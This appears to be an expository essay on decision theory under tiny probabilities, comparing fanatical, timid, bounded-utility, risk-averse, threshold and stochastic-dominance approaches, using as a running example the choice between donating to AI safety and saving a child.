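Theories can be timid in very different ways. If the utility of *n* years is *n*/(*n* + 40), which is bounded, you would make five trades and refuse the sixth, preferring a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years to a 99.4% chance of a million. If you instead ignored all probabilities below one in a million, your theory would still be timid, but you would make 13,808 trades before refusing one and would almost certainly die that night.

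### What timid theories imply

Beckstead and Thomas argue that refusing one of the devil's trades commits you to judgements stranger than the refusal itself. Suppose a raffle gives you a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. A timid theory might rank this at least as high as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of people. Now suppose a winning ticket saves 10,000 people, except that one winning ticket in 100 is faulty and saves only 999. This raffle seems much better. The next change multiplies the main prize by ten again and lowers the faulty ticket's prize to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the faulty ticket saves nobody, and you have a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people. If every change was an improvement, the last raffle is better than the first, and the timid theory is wrong.

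Timid theories also tend to be extremely cautious about large prizes. Suppose the value of extra life has an upper limit, and 10¹⁰ happy years come very close to it. One coin toss gives you 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives you 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads, but the misery on tails lasts one second longer. Someone who values life this way could prefer the first toss, because the extra second of misery matters more to them than all the extra happy years.

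With losses, the same kind of scale encourages gambling. If the badness of misery also has a limit, and 10¹⁰ years of misery come close to that limit, you should prefer a 50% chance of 10⁸⁰ years of misery to 10¹⁰ years for certain. Beckstead and Thomas find this even less plausible. This is a serious problem for anyone who worries that AI could cause enormous suffering.

A timid theory can make today's choices, including choices between AI policies, depend on ancient history. Suppose utility is *n*/(*n* + 1,000), where *n* is the number of good lives in the whole history of the world. If there have been no other good lives, saving 1,000 people for certain is better than a 10% chance of saving 20,000. But if more than 17,000 ancient Egyptians had good lives, the gamble is better, because the utility function is closer to a straight line at larger totals. Wilkinson counts this dependence on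 remote events among the severe problems with rejecting fanaticism.

Beckstead and Thomas give a more extreme example. In a numerical version of it, there is a 50% chance that a distant galaxy, which we can never affect, contains 10¹⁶ good lives. If it does, one project will create 10²⁸ good lives here. Another project has a 5-in-10-trillion chance of creating 10¹⁶ good lives, and can succeed only if the distant galaxy is empty. The first project would create a trillion times as many lives and is a trillion times as likely to succeed. On the scale above, the second is still about ten times as good, because an inhabited galaxy would already bring the world's value so close to the limit that new lives would add almost nothing. Every timid theory gives a similar result in some case of this kind.

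Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* defends the ordinary view that we needn't worry much about tiny probabilities of enormous value. Barrett argues that some arguments for fanaticism refute only the less plausible moderate theories. Others raise difficulties for moderates in general, but fanatics face the same difficulties. Russell's paired games support this reply by showing that, if the possible prizes have no limit, fanatics can't consistently ignore distant galaxies either.

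That helps more with the ancient Egypt case than with the devil case. A fanatic accepts all 50,000 trades, whereas a moderate has to refuse one that looks excellent. But the fanatic has to defend the final ticket, and most of us are more confident that the final ticket is bad than that every trade was good.

### Expected value

A donor with $3,500 could save one child through the vitamin programme or give the money to AI safety, and the rules differ on which to choose. Suppose the gift to AI safety would reduce the risk of extinction by 1.4 × 10⁻¹³, the biotechnology estimate in Tarsney's book, or by 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, Todd's estimate in the same book. If survival would bring 10¹⁷ lives, the gift would save 14,000 lives in expectation on the first estimate and 35 million on the second. A donor who maximizes expected value should give to AI safety on either estimate.

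Tarsney discusses an argument for such long shots that begins with the interests of individuals. In a simplified version, a million villages of 1,000 people each are in danger. You can either save one random village for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving them all. Every villager has a one-in-a-million chance of rescue either way. If the two options are equally good for each person, it's natural to think they are equally good overall. Then a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion people is as good as saving 1,000 people for certain, and the same reasoning works for any other odds.

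Tarsney doesn't think it is always a mistake to let distant galaxies affect a choice. He imagines that a black hole will destroy life on Earth in 50 years, and that humanity has the resources to build only one of two starships. One will work only if the universe is vast and almost certainly full of other civilizations. The other will work only if the universe is small and we are probably alone in it. Both theories of the universe are equally likely, so nobody's prospects depend on which ship we build. Tarsney thinks we could reasonably choose the ship that works if we are alone, because this lowers the risk of leaving a universe with no intelligent life. Someone might choose to save one village for certain for a similar reason.

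Reckless theories have a problem with infinite prizes as well as with expected values that don't converge. If you would give up any sure gain for a tiny chance of a long enough life, you should also give it up for the same chance of living for ever. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future society that is nearly certain, correctly, that nobody can achieve anything of infinite value. It could build a utopia or spend its resources looking for infinite value anyway. A reckless society would probably choose the search and continue however often it failed.

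They add that pursuing infinite value might not change what we should do now, since our descendants are more likely to find it if civilization survives and flourishes. But our main reason to prevent an AI catastrophe would then be the slim chance that someone might later discover something infinitely good, and the deaths of everyone now alive would be a minor consideration.

### Bounded utility

A bounded scale prevents infinite prizes from determining the donor's choice, and does the same for muggers' offers if the limit is low enough. It does much less to prevent small reductions in existential risk from outweighing saving lives. Tarsney explains that if humanity will probably survive and flourish, the world will probably end up near the top of the scale, where saving one more life adds almost nothing.

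Suppose utility is *n*/(*n* + 10¹²), where *n* is the number of good lives still to come, including the child's. If humanity survives, *n* is 10¹⁷ and utility is about 0.99999. If humanity dies out, both are close to zero. Saving the child adds only about 10⁻²² to utility if humanity survives, but about 10⁻¹² if it doesn't. The expected gain from saving the child is therefore roughly the baseline risk of extinction times 10⁻¹². Reducing the probability of extinction by *p* raises expected utility by about *p*.

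| Baseline risk | Smallest risk reduction that beats saving one child |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 1% | 1 in 100 trillion |
| 0.01% | 1 in 10 quadrillion |

If the baseline is lower, the donor should prefer even smaller reductions to saving a child. Tarsney's biotechnology example assumes a 1% baseline, so the reduction of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ is easily large enough for the donor to prefer it.

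The answer depends heavily on the constant in the formula. If we replace 10¹² with 1,000, then with a baseline of 1% the reduction has to be at least 1 in 100,000 to outweigh saving the child, and the donor should save the child on either estimate. The theory doesn't determine which constant is right, so someone who adopts a bounded scale to avoid relying on enormous numbers still has to choose how fast additional lives lose their importance.

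Beckstead and Thomas raise another worry, about people who aren't sure which theory of value is true. Suppose you give 99% of the weight to a scale that can't exceed 1, and 1% to simply counting lives. A 10⁻¹⁶ chance of 10¹⁸ lives adds

0.01 × 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 1

to your total, more than the bounded scale could add for any outcome. They show that you become reckless if you apply expected utility theory to moral uncertainty in this way and give any weight at all to a reckless theory. You could avoid that by acting on whichever theory you find most plausible, or by denying that there is any general rule for handling moral uncertainty.

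### Risk aversion

In expected utility theory, someone who is averse to risk can still accept reckless long shots. Risk aversion means valuing outcomes on a curved scale, like the cautious minister's square root, but only a bounded scale avoids recklessness.

The philosopher Lara Buchak treats attitudes to risk separately from the value of outcomes. In her theory, you start with the utility of the worst outcome and add the gain from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of doing at least as well as the better one. A cautious person might use *r*(*p*) = *p*², which turns a one-half chance into a weight of one quarter. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, this doesn't rule out recklessness. Squaring Pascal's probability of 10⁻¹⁶ gives a weight of 10⁻³², but the mugger can offer 10³⁴ happy days to make up for it.

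Caution can even increase the importance of small reductions in AI risk. Suppose a cautious decision rule weights survival by the square of its probability. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving and a gift raises this by a small amount *d*, the weight on survival rises from 0.9² to (0.9 + *d*)², an increase of about 1.8*d*. With 10¹⁷ lives at stake and *d* equal to 1.4 × 10⁻¹³, the gift is worth about 25,000 lives, compared with 14,000 under expected value. Saving a child is still worth one life, because it improves every outcome by one life.

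The conclusion can change if survival might lead to something worse than extinction. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has argued that risk-averse people who take this possibility seriously might have to prefer extinction. To see how, give extinction a value of 0, a good future +1 and a terrible future −1. Suppose that 30% of the futures in which we survive are terrible and the rest are good. Certain survival then has an expected value of 0.4. The cautious rule gives it

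−1 + 2 × 0.7² = −0.02,

so it ranks certain extinction slightly higher.

The value of a small reduction in risk depends on how likely humanity already is to survive. Under the same assumptions, if the chance of survival is 90%, raising it by *d* is worth 0.44*d*, slightly more than the 0.4*d* of ordinary expected value. If the chance is only 15%, the same increase is worth −0.43*d*, because squaring the small probability of a good future makes it nearly negligible, while the danger of a terrible future gets almost double weight. A pessimist about AI who followed this rule would therefore have to oppose modest safety measures that an optimist following it would support. But the assumed 30% probability of a future worse than extinction is high, and if it were 1%, the increase would have positive value at both baselines.

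### Ignoring small probabilities

The most direct way to avoid paying the mugger is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter in 1714, and Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have more recently defended versions of it. A threshold of one in a million would probably be too high because, as *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* points out, people routinely protect themselves against dangers with about that probability.

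As in the road-crossing example, the result of applying any fixed threshold also depends on how you divide up the risk. A 1-in-100 chance that AI causes extinction this century averages about 1 in 5 billion per minute, so someone with a threshold of one in a million would take the danger seriously over the century but ignore it minute by minute. In a lottery with ten million tickets, every possible result would fall below the threshold, leaving nothing to evaluate.

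Tarsney mentions more careful rules for ignoring improbable outcomes. One ignores outcomes that are much less likely than the most likely one. Another ignores the least likely outcomes up to some total probability. Neither fails when every outcome is improbable, but both still depend on how you divide the possibilities into outcomes.

It's also unclear which probability the donor's rule should apply to. On the 1% baseline, the probability of extinction is almost exactly 1% whether or not the donor gives to AI safety, which is too high for a rule about improbable outcomes to exclude. The donor can reject the gift by applying the rule to the 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ chance that it will make the difference. But then, as with the 10,000 researchers, the rule would give no weight to any of the small contributions that together achieve something worthwhile. About 71 million such gifts would pay for the whole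 biosecurity programme, which a government with the same threshold could fund.

Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* gives a different reason for using zero. Our evidence is often too coarse to support any definite probability for a very unlikely outcome, so in some cases we may have good reason to round down. This seems right in Pascal's mugging, since Pascal has no evidence that could distinguish 10⁻¹⁶ from 10⁻³⁰. For a donor, whether to round down depends on where the tiny probability comes from. If it is a small share of a large programme with a well-supported effect, rounding it to zero throws away information. But dividing a programme's supposed benefit among 71 million people doesn't improve the evidence if nobody can tell whether the programme helps at all.

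### Cutting off the tails

Beckstead and Thomas describe an improved rule called tail discounting. You rank each option's outcomes from worst to best and set aside the extremes, for example the worst 0.01% and the best 0.01%. Then you compare the expected values of what remains, and use the extremes only to break ties. This rule gives the same answer whether you consider a century or a minute, because all the ways of going extinct are grouped near the bottom of the ranking and have a combined probability of 1%.

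Under this rule, Pascal can refuse the mugger, because the 10⁻¹⁶ chance that the mugger keeps his promise falls within the top 0.01% of outcomes, which the rule ignores. The rule also ignores a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity fills the galaxy, so using it answers critics who object to relying on very improbable futures.

Setting aside a small part of the probability doesn't answer critics who object to tiny reductions in risk. If the chance of extinction is 1%, most of that 1% lies outside the part set aside, so a reduction of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ counts in full. As long as a future of 10¹⁷ lives is fairly likely, the donor should still choose AI safety over saving the child.

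The cut-off also has odd consequences. A government that followed this rule might spend an enormous amount to lower the risk of extinction to 0.01%, and then refuse to spend anything to lower it further. Beckstead and Thomas note that near the threshold, the rule can rank a chance of creating a single life at least as high as a very slightly smaller chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives.

### Why a complete ban on long shots goes in circles

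Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that people who dislike fanaticism should also dislike giving full weight to tiny changes in a middling probability. A vote slightly raises a candidate's already reasonable chance of winning, rather than turning certain defeat into a slim hope of victory. Reducing existential risk is similar. To rule out fanaticism in real decisions, you'd have to say that a large enough sure benefit always outweighs a small enough change in the probability of any outcome, whatever its baseline probability.

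Tarsney proves that this leads in a circle. Suppose an official believes that saving 1,000 people for certain always outweighs a small enough risk of any loss. To keep the example short, let "small enough" mean one in four. There are four equally likely scenarios, and the numbers below count thousands of people saved. Each step saves another 1,000 people in every scenario but loses 4,000 in one of them.

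| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After step 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After step 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| After step 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| After step 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The official considers every step an improvement but ends up back at the start. If each step lost 5,000 people instead, every scenario would finish at 3, which is worse than the start. With a threshold of one in a million, the same result would take a million scenarios and a million steps. Suppose a million AI projects would each save 1,000 people but cause extinction in a different one of those scenarios. The official would approve every project, and together they would make extinction certain.

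Besides the ban itself, the proof assumes only that any outcome can be made better, that you prefer a better outcome for certain to a worse one for certain, and that your preferences don't go in a circle. Bounded utility and tail discounting both satisfy these assumptions, so they must sometimes rank a tiny change in probability above a large sure benefit.

Tarsney describes a rule, quantile discounting, that would tell the donor to save the child at any baseline. It compares two options percentile by percentile and ignores any advantage confined to a narrow enough range of percentiles. But it produces circular preferences. Tarsney considers this a very serious drawback, though he doesn't completely rule out accepting such preferences, since the circles can be so long that nobody could easily exploit them. A bounded scale with an outcome at the very top also complies with the ban, but then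 a good enough world couldn't get any better, and saving someone's life in it would be worth nothing.

### A permissive rule

Tarsney concludes from the Blue and Green games that full fanaticism is irrational, and from the circle that a complete ban on long shots is irrational too. He thinks a range of attitudes between these extremes is rational. In his view, a rational person may use any bounded utility function that always ranks better outcomes higher, including one that agrees with expected value up to unimaginably large numbers. They may also have no preference between some long shots and some sure gains.

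Having no preference between two options can lead to a bad series of choices. Suppose a donor has no preference between giving $3,500 to AI safety and giving $3,500 to the vitamin programme, and also none between the AI safety gift and giving only $3,000 to the vitamin programme. The donor could turn down the $3,500 vitamin gift in favour of AI safety, then switch to the $3,000 vitamin gift, which is plainly worse than the one they turned down. Tarsney's solution is that a donor who turns down the larger vitamin gift should plan not to choose the smaller one later.

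On this view, the donor who chooses AI safety and the one who saves the child can both be rational. This reasonably describes how thoughtful people disagree about such choices, but it doesn't much help someone decide what to do. Tarsney concedes that the theory may seem to permit too much, but replies that we have less freedom in real choices than the theory suggests.

### When uncertainty settles the choice

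Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, argued that under certain conditions stochastic dominance supports many of the same choices as expected value. Taken on its own, a long shot can't dominate saving a child, because saving the child is certain to do some good. But we don't know how much good and bad there is in the rest of the world and its history, which neither option changes. When that uncertain amount is added to the value of each option, the long shot can dominate. Wilkinson's gamble beat saving a person in the Indus Valley example because of the same kind of uncertainty.

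Tarsney measures our uncertainty about the total value of everything else by the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile, which has a 50% chance of containing the true value. Suppose this range is *S* lives wide and, as in Wilkinson's example, we ask whether the world reaches some level of total value near the middle. Saving one child has a chance of about 1/(2*S*) of making the difference, and a long shot with probability *p* of an enormous gain has a chance of about *p*/2. The long shot is therefore more likely to make the difference if *p* is greater than 1/*S*.

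If the safe option saves *s* lives and the long shot would save *S*, the long shot needs a probability of success greater than about *s*/*S*. To dominate, the long shot must also offer at least as high a chance of reaching any given total. This requires very high and very low totals to be more likely than they would be on a bell curve. When these conditions hold, even someone with a bounded utility function should choose the long shot.

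To estimate *S*, Tarsney assumes that everyone's welfare counts equally and can be added up. Over 100 billion people have lived, and historians' estimates could easily be wrong by billions. There have been vastly more animals, and nobody knows whether their lives were good or bad on average. Tarsney thinks it is reasonable to count an average vertebrate as at least a ten-thousandth of a person. If that makes *S* 10¹⁴ lives, a long shot that costs as much as saving one child needs a probability above 10⁻¹⁴.

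The donor's gift also has to lead to an enormous future, and preventing extinction this century doesn't guarantee one. Tarsney thinks it would be too pessimistic to give humanity less than a 1-in-100 chance of realizing most of its potential if it survives.

| | Biotechnology estimate | Todd's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction for $3,500 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Chance that the gift secures an enormous future | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹² |
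| Chance needed if *S* is 10¹⁴ lives | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Does the gift dominate saving the child? | No | Yes |

The donor doesn't have to be confident that Todd is right. A 1-in-100 chance that his estimate is correct raises the gift's chance of success to at least 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is enough. Tarsney therefore thinks gifts like this probably dominate saving a child, and that any reasonable theory should recommend them.

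The result depends heavily on whether we count animals. If we leave them out and set *S* at 10 billion lives, the gift needs a one-in-10-billion chance, and even Todd's estimate is nearly 30 times too low. A donor who doubts that the happiness of prehistoric fish matters could therefore go on saving children. So could a donor who rejects adding up welfare across all lives.

A career in AI safety passes more easily. If it costs $10 million, the same money would save about 2,900 children. With *S* at 10¹⁴, the career needs about a 3 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of securing the enormous future to match that in expectation. A researcher with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction has a 10⁻⁸ chance of securing that future, which is over 300 times the required chance. But the career also fails if *S* is only 10 billion.

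Below the threshold, dominance no longer requires anyone to take the gamble, however large the payoff. For example, you could at any time be infected, without symptoms, by a new virus that could end humanity. To maximize expected value, you might have to wear protective equipment to work and never go to a restaurant again. Tarsney's argument doesn't require this if the precautions reduce the risk by less than 10⁻¹⁴ for each life's worth of sacrifice. For the same reason, it would require a donor to pay for Bostrom's reduction of 10⁻²⁰ only if the price were below about a third of a cent.

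Pascal would have to hand over his wallet even with a bounded utility function, if he counted everyone's happiness equally and was as uncertain about the rest of the world as Tarsney suggests. His wallet is worth one happy day to him, or 1/20,000 of a life if a life contains about 20,000 days, so the threshold probability for giving it up is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. The probability he gave the mugger was 10⁻¹⁶, which is above that threshold. If he had said 10⁻¹⁹, which is below it, he could have refused every offer.

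Tarsney's argument also does not support an AI safety project that is at least as likely to cause extinction as to prevent it. In that case, saving the child is the dominant choice.
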